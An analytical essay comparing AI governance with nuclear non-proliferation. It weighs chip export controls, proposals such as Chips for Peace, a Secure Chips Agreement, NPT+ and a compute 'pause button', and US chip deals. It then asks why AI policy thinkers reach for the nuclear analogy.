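Hendrycks and colleagues propose export controls to keep AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They do not expect the controls to restrain China. They expect the great powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they think China and the United States share an interest in keeping chips from less predictable actors. Their plan is closer than current American policy to the original purpose of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the Soviet Union helped to found during the Cold War.

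But small groups are the hardest target for chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues justify the plan by citing a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests. That supports limits on who can train a powerful model, but a terrorist group would be more likely to download one and run it on a few dozen chips, either owned or rented by the hour under a false name. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers, but the satellite study in Koopmanschap and Barten's review missed every site below 10 megawatts, and such a group would need far less than one megawatt.

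Besides chip controls, their plan includes "information security", meaning the protection of model weights from theft, and safeguards that make AI companies' own products refuse dangerous requests. The plan would have to rely mostly on these two parts to stop small groups, and neither helps once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model. A nuclear supplier that makes a bad sale can sometimes get the material back. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. Published weights can't be recovered this way because other copies may remain.

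## Could access to chips be traded for restraint, as the nuclear treaty traded access to reactors?

An export ban can keep chips from a country, but it gives that country no reason to want the ban to last. The nuclear system was meant to give countries a reason to support its limits. Countries that promised not to build a bomb could still obtain reactors, fuel and training, and they stood to lose these if they cheated.

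Only a dual-use technology can itself be offered in exchange for military restraint. A supplier can offer civilian reactors to countries that forgo nuclear weapons, but it cannot offer a civilian version of landmines, because they have no peaceful use. The exchange also requires that the buyer cannot easily get the technology elsewhere and can benefit from it without using it militarily.

### Atoms for Peace and the NPT

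The United States at first refused to share nuclear technology. A 1946 law closed its programme even to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. The Soviet Union nevertheless ended the American monopoly by testing a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material contribute some of it to a common stock, which a new international agency would distribute for medicine, farming and electricity.

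Congress relaxed the law in 1954, and the United States began supplying research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries under separate agreements. One of these reactors started up in Tehran in 1967, using uranium enriched to about 93%. The new agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 but never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. Its statute still reflects his plan. The IAEA must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose.

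The NPT turned these separate deals into a general exchange. Four of its articles contain the main terms:

- Article II: countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.
- Article III: those countries accept IAEA safeguards, and all members agree to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to them only under safeguards.
- Article IV: every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help others to develop it should do so.
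- Article VI: every member, including the five recognised nuclear powers, will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

In the nuclear treaty, the promise of restraint is firmer than the promises made in return. IAEA inspectors check whether a country has diverted nuclear material, but nobody checks whether suppliers have shared enough technology, and Article VI sets no date for disarmament.

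It is hard to tell how much the offer of reactors contributed to restraint. Many treaty members had American or Soviet protection, and many others had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes an argument that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The offer of peaceful technology probably made it easier for governments to defend joining a treaty they had other reasons to join.

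### What the exchange cost

India's nuclear test showed the risk of supplying nuclear technology in return for a promise that nobody checked. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and the agreement did not provide for inspections. India separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel in its own plant and exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974.

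The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The term sounded more plausible then than it does now, because American and Soviet engineers had been studying the use of nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours. But the same explosives could also destroy a city. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of their agreement, and it ended nuclear cooperation with India after the test.

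India had not joined the NPT, so its test is stronger evidence against supplying reactors without safeguards than against the treaty. What happened later was worse for the treaty. A 1978 American law required customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for two American-built power reactors at Tarapur. France took over the supply in 1982. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its own requirement for safeguards on all facilities, which opened nuclear trade to India even though it had kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty.

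India stayed out partly because it considered the treaty unfair. The NPT recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers, so it divides its members into those that may have the bomb and those that may not. Article VI was supposed to make this division temporary. The world's arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

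### Four versions for AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's idea into a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that follows the NPT more closely. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) examines an option called NPT+, which combines non-proliferation with rules on how the few states that have advanced AI may use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop any training run above a set size.

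| | What members get | What they give up | Who checks | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NPT** | Peaceful nuclear technology | Nuclear weapons, except for five states | IAEA | Suppliers withhold most nuclear goods |
| **Chips for Peace** | Chips, and a share of AI's benefits | Unregulated frontier AI, and the freedom to supply outsiders | An international body, other members and national intelligence agencies | They lose access to frontier hardware and software |
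| **Secure Chips Agreement** | Permission to buy the best chips in large numbers | Frontier training outside agreed safety rules | A new International AI Agency | They cannot buy many of the best chips until they comply |
| **NPT+** | AI services and economic help | Development of the most advanced AI, except for a few powers | Mainly the leading powers, which track goods crossing borders | They face export controls and other pressure |
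| **Pause button** | Computing below the limit, and the same halt for rivals | All training above the limit | Auditors of chips, suppliers and usage records | They face blocked chips, fines and seizures |

Under Chips for Peace, an international body would set safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The standards would cover only models that could contribute to a catastrophe. Richer members would pay for benefits such as subsidised use of AI models, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to decide which of these they need.

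O'Keefe also warns that a country could take the benefits and then leave the club. North Korea did something similar when it withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and used its plutonium for bombs. The danger depends on the form of the benefit. A country that leaves with 50,000 chips in its own data center can keep using them, but the supplier can switch off a subsidised service that runs abroad.

The Secure Chips Agreement copies the export rule in Article III of the NPT. Its members would sell the best AI chips in quantity only to countries that an International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Because a few countries dominate the supply chain, a small group could start the agreement. It would begin with a chip registry, then add audits and security features on the chips. The rule that cuts off non-members would come last. Until then, the plan would mostly improve export controls,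 with little exchange of access for restraint.

Belfield expects the agreement to exclude China at first but argues that it would offer China a way to regain access to chips. That offer was more attractive in 2024, when American rules barred China from buying the best chips. Since January 2026, Washington has approved some sales to China without asking for safety rules on training, so China would now gain less by accepting such rules.

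NPT+ accepts a permanent division between a few powers with the most advanced AI and everyone else. In exchange, excluded countries would receive economic help and could use the finished models through a controlled online service. The system appeals to the leading powers because it protects their position and does not require inspectors in their data centers. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to come under pressure because excluded countries would resent what they lose and companies in the leading countries would want to sell to them anyway. They also expect support for controls to weaken as the danger seems to fade, which happened when a looser arrangement replaced the West's Cold War export controls.

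Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+, limits on AI development that inspectors could verify, and an international monopoly on the technology. They conclude that it is too early to say which of the three is most feasible.

The pause button relies more on restriction than on reward. Special hardware would block training runs above a computing limit, governments would cap chip production, and a registry would track each chip to its user. An expert panel would lower the limit as developers learned to do more with less computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues in effect treat very large training runs as a landmine treaty treats landmines, as having no safe version to share. Ordinary computing would remain available below the limit, so a government could still punish a violator by withholding chips.

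### Goods that are already on sale

Eisenhower offered countries reactors and fuel they could not already buy, because American law had kept both off the market. Until 1964 private American companies could not own enriched uranium, so the government could decide who received it and at what price. By contrast, companies and individuals in most countries already buy AI services, and many countries could import advanced chips freely until recently. A government that wants to offer chips as a reward would first have to restrict access to them.

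The Biden administration tried something like this in January 2025 with its rule on AI diffusion, which divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, a second group that included China and Russia was already under an arms embargo, and most of the world fell in between. A country in the middle group could import about 50,000 advanced chips in total from 2025 through 2027, and could double that number by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and technology security.

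The middle group included NATO members. Turkel notes in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania were among the critics. Their position resembled the old complaint about the NPT, but the NPT had not taken away reactors they could already buy, so they also had a new grievance. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the abandoned rule in November 2026.

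Private ownership also makes it expensive for governments to give chips away. A government can refuse Nvidia an export licence, but to give chips to a poor country it has to buy them at the market price. O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to need a sizable budget and points out that funding has often been a problem for arms control. Nuclear suppliers also had commercial motives, and AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* cites the Cold War as an example of rivals competing to sell nuclear power while signing arms control agreements. But reactor sales were never close to the size of today's chip market, so the chip companies that want fewer conditions have much more money at stake than reactor suppliers did.

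### What a buyer would give up

A power station produces the same electricity whether or not inspectors visit it. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and in return received American nuclear cooperation. A South Korean company then built four reactors there, which supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. Because the reactors run on imported fuel, the Emirates gave up very little that their power stations needed.

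A country that accepts limits on large training runs may give up something it wanted the chips for. It may want a model that handles its own languages well, that a foreign government cannot switch off, or that has military uses. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still generate nuclear electricity, but a ban on large training runs would make it depend on others for the best models.

This objection is strongest for the few countries that could afford to train frontier models. Most could not, so they would be giving up an option they were never likely to use, as many NPT members did. CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank that estimated chip smuggling, recommends offering useful AI applications partly to reduce demand for national computing power. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* favours cloud services run by American companies, particularly for countries that are not close allies.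 Both ideas resemble selling reactor fuel instead of enrichment plants. The customer has to trust the supplier not to cut it off, and the sudden suspension of two Anthropic models for every user in June 2026 made that trust harder.

A separate difficulty is that no leading power has accepted an international limit on its own training runs. Chips for Peace would at least apply its safety rules to its founders, but O'Keefe says the proposal depends on private companies doing most frontier development. A government that regulates companies strictly may still be reluctant to restrain its own military programme. NPT+ leaves the leading powers the most freedom, so other countries could make the same complaint about it as they do about the NPT.

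China could not be an ordinary customer in any of these plans. Hatz recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to the United Nations for international atomic control, because it saw the plan as a way to keep the American lead. The Chinese government could reasonably see an American-led chip club the same way. A club could still trade access for restraint with other countries, but only while China does not offer them the same goods without the conditions.

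### How much leverage does scarcity give?

Supporters of these plans reply that the best chips remain scarce, whatever happens in the market for AI services. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Belfield adds that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips, because a company has to keep buying new ones to compete at the frontier. A supplier therefore keeps its influence after the first delivery.

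Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s when its suppliers cut it off. It can complete a frontier training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. If the largest runs keep doubling in size every six months, as they did between 2010 and early 2023, a frontier run will be 16 times larger after two years. The same cluster would need about 15 months to complete it, and by then the country's rivals would be doing even larger runs.

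But the cluster would not become less capable in absolute terms. If better algorithms tripled its efficiency each year, it could train a given model with a ninth of the computing after two years. Cutting off chip supplies is therefore a serious threat to a country that wants to lead in AI, but a much weaker one to a country that would be satisfied with a model that was dangerous two years ago. Suppliers of reactor fuel had a more dependable hold over their customers, because a power station eventually stops without fuel.

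In both cases, the leverage lasts only while suppliers act together. The American refusal to fuel Tarapur achieved little once France agreed to supply the fuel instead. O'Keefe concedes that a successful independent chip industry in China would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined it. Chinese factories could do this without matching Nvidia, as long as they made enough chips of adequate quality for customers who disliked the club's conditions.

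### What Washington asks of its customers

The United States already attaches conditions to chip exports, but its main aim is to sell more. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI packages. According to IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, groups of companies propose the packages, and federal agencies help the chosen groups with financing. The deals must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". One of the agencies, the Export-Import Bank, has more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*.

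In March 2026, the department invited industry to submit proposals for the programme. By mid-November it had chosen the first 33 packages, and it planned to start taking applications for specific sales on 30 November, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a report from the Chinese newswire 财联社. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes American policy as having two tracks: tighter reviews of chip exports, and the promotion of American technology and security standards.

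*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) criticises the programme for naming no target countries and having vague selection criteria. It argues that the government should use the programme for foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The same objection applies to any attempt to trade chips for restraint, because if a sale would go ahead without public money, the money buys no additional promise from the customer.

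A deal with Qatar shows what the conditions look like in practice. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 23 November 2026) set out plans to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the department's current name for AI.) Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The total is about three times what a country could have imported under the doubled Biden quota, although that rule had separate allowances for approved companies.

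Qatar must meet requirements on physical security, remote access and customer identity, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. These conditions are meant to stop chips or computing time from reaching the wrong people. The announcement mentions no limit on what QAI may train. Even if its 100,000 chips were no faster than H100s, QAI could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month.

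The deal is therefore closer to the conditions on a fighter aircraft sale than to the NPT. The customer promises to protect the goods and keep them from third parties, but doesn't promise to give up any dangerous use of its own. CNAS recommended safeguards on Gulf data centers in 2025 partly so that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would not overtake the United States in computing. That aim would appeal to Washington, but it gives the customer no reason to see the arrangement as a shared safety measure.

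Chip deals are also part of wider relationships. The Qatar announcement presents the sale as building on an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that when Washington loosened controls on the Emirates that July, the change also covered military items and commercial satellites. Washington could find it hard to cut off a customer's chips over a safety breach if doing so endangered the rest of the relationship. The United States and its allies faced the same problem with nuclear customers, and often put the alliance first.

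### One body with two jobs

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would spread the technology and police it. Belfield defends this combination because help with the technology gives countries a reason to accept inspection, and notes that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the IAEA. Many of them have no power reactors but use the agency's help with cancer treatment or pest control, so a purely policing agency would have less to offer them.

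Officials who want a technology to succeed may overlook its faults. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and critics accused it of neglecting safety. In 1974 Congress split up the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency.

The IAEA has avoided the worst of this conflict. It does not earn money from reactor sales, and separate departments handle safeguards and technical help. Members' compulsory contributions pay for most of the safeguards work, while technical help depends mainly on voluntary ones. Its inspectors also work on fairly definite questions, such as whether 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing. Inspectors at an AI agency would have to judge whether a model was too dangerous, with no agreed measure of danger. A wish to see the technology spread could influence that judgment more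 easily than it could influence a count of fuel rods.

The conflict is sharper at the Commerce Department, because it measures its success partly in exports. Its trade arm, the International Trade Administration, runs the *National SI Center* (2026), which it calls the "primary national gateway" for American AI exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides whether those exports are safe, answers to the same secretary. Unnamed sources have accused the bureau's head of rushing approvals of chip sales to China.

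In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its strictest rule of the year, which covers renting chips to Chinese companies. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, but does not explain why officials outside the department that sells the chips did this work.

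## Does dual use explain why AI policy thinkers turn to the nuclear comparison?

The nuclear treaty is the best-known attempt to spread a technology for peaceful use while policing its dangerous use. That may be why people who want the benefits of AI without its worst harms so often turn to the nuclear comparison. Bill Gates came close to giving this reason in 2019, when he described AI and nuclear technology as rare examples of technologies "that are both promising and dangerous", as Horowitz and Kahn recall.

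If dual use is the main reason AI policy thinkers turn to the nuclear comparison, we would expect them to say so. We would also expect them to draw mostly on the parts of nuclear history where peaceful and military uses overlapped, such as the IAEA and the NPT, and much less on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. And we would expect people to compare other dual-use technologies to the bomb about as often as they compare AI to it.

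### What 43 works took from nuclear history

The best evidence comes from the review by Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or argued for extending existing law to AI weapons. That left 43 works, which Hatz sorted into four problem areas. The last column below is an interpretation, not one of Hatz's findings.

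| Problem area | What authors borrow | Does it depend on the overlap of peaceful and dangerous uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Scientists' warnings, wartime secrecy, postwar plans for international control | Only the postwar plans |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence, races between rivals, control of key inputs | Only the control of inputs |
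| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT, missile treaties | Yes for the IAEA and NPT, no for missile treaties |
| Domestic safety regulation | Reactor licensing, liability law, accident reporting | No |

The works on domestic safety are about accidents. They note, for example, that nuclear operators have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, and they recommend the same duty for AI developers. This would be a sensible lesson even if nobody could make a bomb out of uranium, and the same works also take lessons from civil aviation and medicines.

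Authors give dual use as a reason for the comparison. Hatz lists it among the common similarities, along with the power of both technologies to transform society, their origins in scientific breakthroughs and their strategic importance. But authors often base the argument on how much harm each technology could do. Their stated reasons are also weak evidence of their motives, because an author who has already decided to write about the bomb has to justify the choice, and dual use is an easy similarity to defend.

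Hatz's selection of works probably makes dual use look more important than it is. The search terms included "IAEA", "atoms for peace" and "nonproliferation", which favour works on the institutions that grew out of the overlap. The review also has no comparison group of authors who considered nuclear history but chose another precedent.

### Early fears and later institutions

The early works in the review often examined the years around the discovery of fission in 1938. In 2015 Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success. In 2022 Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would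 learn the main ideas and leave them little time.

Neither lesson depends on nuclear power stations. Both authors were interested in people who saw a catastrophe coming and had to decide what to do. Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 history of the years 1944 to 1951 is closer to dual use, since the plans it covers would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. But it is mainly about why governments briefly took such radical plans seriously.

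According to Hatz, more recent works often present AI as a strategically important dual-use technology and draw on the IAEA, the NPT or arms control treaties. Hatz thinks this shift arguably reflects how fast AI has developed. By 2024, governments had an AI industry to regulate, with products, exports and customers, so the history of reactor regulation may have seemed more relevant than the years when physicists worried about reactors.

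The shift is not clear-cut. Hatz also cites Ord, Zaidi and Dafoe as mentioning dual use, and a 2019 article by Matthijs Maas on military AI mentioned it too. Only two years separate Ord's study from many of the later works. The American chip controls of October 2022 also gave writers a controlled physical product to compare with uranium. Still, the pattern suggests that dual use better explains which part of nuclear history people cite than why they turned to nuclear history at all.

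### Too many technologies are dual-use

Machine tools, lasers, drones and satellites all have civilian and military uses, but people seldom compare them with nuclear weapons. Encryption is an especially clear case. Until 1996 the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as munitions, although banks needed the same software to protect their customers' money. The argument over encryption was mostly about privacy, policing and trade.

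Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for RAND, an American research organisation. All four are dual-use in at least the broad sense, so policymakers cannot judge which one AI most resembles from dual use alone. Vermeer looks instead at how dangerous a technology is, how many resources it takes to develop, whether people agree about the risks, and whether there are physical assets to control.

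On this basis, Vermeer recommends different models for different kinds of AI. An international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, needs large resources, and depends on equipment that outsiders can monitor. Genetic engineering is a closer model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, and the internet is a closer model for AI that poses little risk. Vermeer advises caution about copying the rules for encryption.

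A rough comparison shows how much AI and nuclear technology have in common besides dual use:

| Technology | Dual use | Could kill millions | Race between great powers | Physical ingredient that is hard to get | International inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Yes |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | Yes | Yes | Mostly in the past | No | No |
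| Chemicals | Yes | Much less likely | Mostly in the past | Some controlled ingredients | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | Between spy agencies | No | No |
| AI | Yes | Disputed | Yes | AI chips | No |

Dual use and the potential for catastrophe don't seem to be enough to explain why AI policy thinkers turn to the nuclear comparison. Pathogen research has both features, yet Hatz finds that nuclear models appear dominant, especially in proposals about global catastrophes and international security. Someone who wants enforceable limits on AI has less to copy from biology, where the main treaty has no inspectors.

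### Fear of catastrophe and fear of China

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls nuclear weapons the "obvious analogue" and cites others who made the comparison. Elon Musk said AI posed a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

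Guterres and Altman named institutions that regulate peaceful uses, but alarm about extinction prompted such proposals. Horowitz and Kahn describe how Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly answered a question about a weapon by citing an agency that inspects power stations. An interviewer asked him about Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and was later haunted by them. Hassabis called for an international institution to govern AI and gave the IAEA as an example.

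Specialists also emphasized harm over dual use at a meeting of more than 60 AI and nuclear experts in Washington in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that they frequently compared the two technologies, focusing on the catastrophes both might cause and mentioning dual use as an additional similarity. The meeting was about nuclear risk, so this is not a neutral sample.

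Before the meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment wrote a short paper for the participants. He writes that people who believe AI could be catastrophic naturally look for precedents in other periods of abrupt technological change. He discusses seven lessons from the nuclear age, and only two of them, on controlling fissile material and on the NPT bargain, depend much on civilian nuclear technology. The others include vetting the people who operate dangerous systems and recognising a breakthrough when it happens. Well after the first Soviet test in 1949, for instance, President Truman seems to have doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

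Fear of a rival can also lead people to compare AI to nuclear technology, even if they don't want inspections. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives two examples. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI first. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The commission wanted to build AI faster, and the story of physicists beating Germany to the bomb would have suited that aim just as well if nuclear power had never been developed.

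Comparisons involving superintelligence also draw on nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* finds that experts and officials regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence with the invention of nuclear weapons, and look for lessons in the Manhattan Project, the short American nuclear monopoly and Cold War deterrence.

AI's many civilian uses weaken this version of the comparison. Hatz reports that most of the scholars in the review avoid calling the whole competition over AI an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Specialists at the Washington meeting raised a related objection to using the Manhattan Project as a model, which is that the American government built the bomb itself, whereas private companies are building AI. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project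 at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centers at over $400 billion.

### Chips, bold plans and habit

Both nuclear weapons and advanced AI require physical things that are hard to make. This helps explain the recent interest in export controls and registries, since a regulator can count chips but not copies of an algorithm. Hatz finds that the difficulty of inspecting software has led several authors to focus on hardware.

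It is less clear that chips first drew people to the comparison. Someone who already has nuclear controls in mind will look for AI's equivalent of uranium, and chips are the best candidate. Without the nuclear example, the same person might have paid more attention to data, staff or the companies themselves. The comparison in the early works on Szilárd and wartime secrecy did not depend on having a material to control.

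Nuclear history also offers precedents for unusually bold plans. People who want the United States and China to stop training their most powerful models can point to few cases of great powers considering a comparable sacrifice, apart from the postwar plans for international control of atomic energy. Hatz notes that milder approaches to AI, such as the European Union's AI Act and the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draw on other traditions, including product safety law. This could be because people choose nuclear precedents when they want drastic measures. Fear of catastrophe would explain the pattern equally well, since people who expect a catastrophe tend to want such measures.

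The simplest explanation is habit. Gibbons says that analysts have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the nuclear comparison seems to have prevailed. Once a comparison is popular, people have a reason to write about it. Vermeer chose the four technologies in the RAND study primarily because influential people had already proposed copying how governments regulated them. Hatz recommends further study of the nuclear comparison partly because policymakers already use it.

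AI groups looking for people who have spent their careers on a catastrophic technology can also find more of them in nuclear policy than in most other fields. Scientists who had worked on the first bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945, and it still works on nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped to organise and pay for the federation's 2026 meeting.

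All this evidence about motives is indirect. It comes from what authors wrote in their introductions, what public figures said in interviews and which parts of history they borrowed. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations more clearly. Researchers could describe an unnamed technology to several groups, changing one feature at a time, such as whether it has civilian uses, whether it could kill millions or whether two great powers are racing to build it. They could then ask each group which past technology it most resembles.

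The available evidence suggests that AI policy thinkers first turn to the nuclear comparison mainly because they fear catastrophe, and partly because of rivalry and habit. Dual use matters more once they have made the comparison and need a policy. Bans on weapons such as landmines are a poor model for AI, which hundreds of millions of people use. The IAEA and the NPT are more promising models because they were meant to let civilian use continue.

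### From a weapon to a material

People often switch between comparing AI to a bomb and comparing it to uranium, though the two comparisons imply very different policies. A responsible government would not sell a bomb to a rival under any conditions, because bombs have no ordinary civilian customers. Governments do sell uranium, under rules, because millions of people use it indirectly through nuclear electricity.

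At Davos on 20 January 2026, a week after the US government cleared the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the decision "crazy". Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* includes the rest of the sentence, in which the seller was also "bragging that Boeing made the casings". The joke was aimed at people who defend the sales because an American company profits from them.

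Amodei's remark leaves dual use out of the comparison. Alibaba can use an H200 to recommend shoes or to train a model that breaks into computers, but a warhead has no civilian use. Choosing North Korea as the buyer adds to the effect, since China already has nuclear weapons and is one of America's largest trading partners. By that evening, Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) had shortened the point further, reporting that Amodei had compared AI chips to nuclear weapons.

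Amodei may still have been right to oppose the sales. He argued that they would help a rival and seriously affect American security, which could be true even if the chips are nothing like warheads. He also had interests on both sides. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips, while Nvidia, according to TechRadar, had invested more than $10 billion in Anthropic.

In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the remark to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang called it "lunacy" to compare AI with such things. Patel then compared AI to enriched uranium instead, saying that it had positive and negative uses and that the United States did not want to send enriched uranium to other countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy". Patel asked why a chip was not a weapon if it could run a model that exploited flaws in all American software. He later settled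 on the weaker claim that AI computing "enables a weapon of a kind".

Patel drew the wrong conclusion from the more careful-sounding comparison to uranium. Countries routinely sell each other enriched uranium as reactor fuel, usually under IAEA safeguards. Between 1995 and 2013 the United States bought fuel that Russia had made by diluting uranium from its weapons programme. If chips were like enriched uranium, that would be a reason to sell them under strict conditions and ban only the most dangerous grade. That policy is closer to the American rule Amodei was attacking than to the ban he wanted.

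Huang answered that Patel's logic would also apply to microprocessors, memory chips and electricity. This is a good objection to Patel's reason, since almost everything useful has positive and negative uses. But it does not show that AI chips should be free of controls, because a rule can cover very powerful chips and leave ordinary ones alone. Patel pointed out that the United States already restricts the equipment for making the most advanced memory.

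When Patel brought up uranium again, Huang gave a more practical answer. He said an AI chip was not enriched uranium but "a chip that they can make themselves". That is a checkable claim about whether export controls work. Huang said that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, while Kessler, the American export-control official, had put Huawei's limit for 2025 at 200,000. The two figures may cover different chips and periods, but they support very different views of what a ban could achieve. Huang had an obvious reason to prefer the larger figure, since his company would have made the sales.

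Patel's best argument, which did not rely on the uranium comparison, was that there was no key threshold and any additional computing would help China train a better model and run more copies of it. A million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. For a bomb, by contrast, the first 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium matter far more than the next 25. Without a threshold, each chip sale does some harm and some good. Huang wanted to discuss chips in those terms, though he put much more weight on the benefits to American industry.

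Press coverage then merged the two comparisons. NDTV's *'Lunacy': Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea'* runs Huang's answers together, so that he seems to call Amodei's remark about weapons both lunacy and a lousy analogy. In the interview, the second phrase was his answer to Patel's question about uranium, which the article does not mention.

### The critics and a defence

Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who work in the nuclear field, criticise the nuclear comparison in a 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs. Gibbons quotes their argument that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. AI companies regularly release models to the public, but no government has ever made a working nuclear weapon publicly available.

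Civilian nuclear history offers a partial parallel. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, governments published once-secret information about reactors and the chemistry of separating plutonium, partly to encourage peaceful use. But readers still needed a reactor and a reprocessing plant to apply it, so LaRoche and Panda's objection is still strong when the comparison is with dual-use technology.

LaRoche and Panda (2026) returned to the subject in October with *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, in which they ask why AI's leading figures so often favour the comparison with nuclear weapons. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was for nuclear weapons. The order of events in the United States fits this priority, since Congress put nuclear technology under civilian control in 1946, eleven years before the IAEA opened. Writing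 with James McKeon, however, Panda calls verification one of the areas where the comparison still offers useful guidance.

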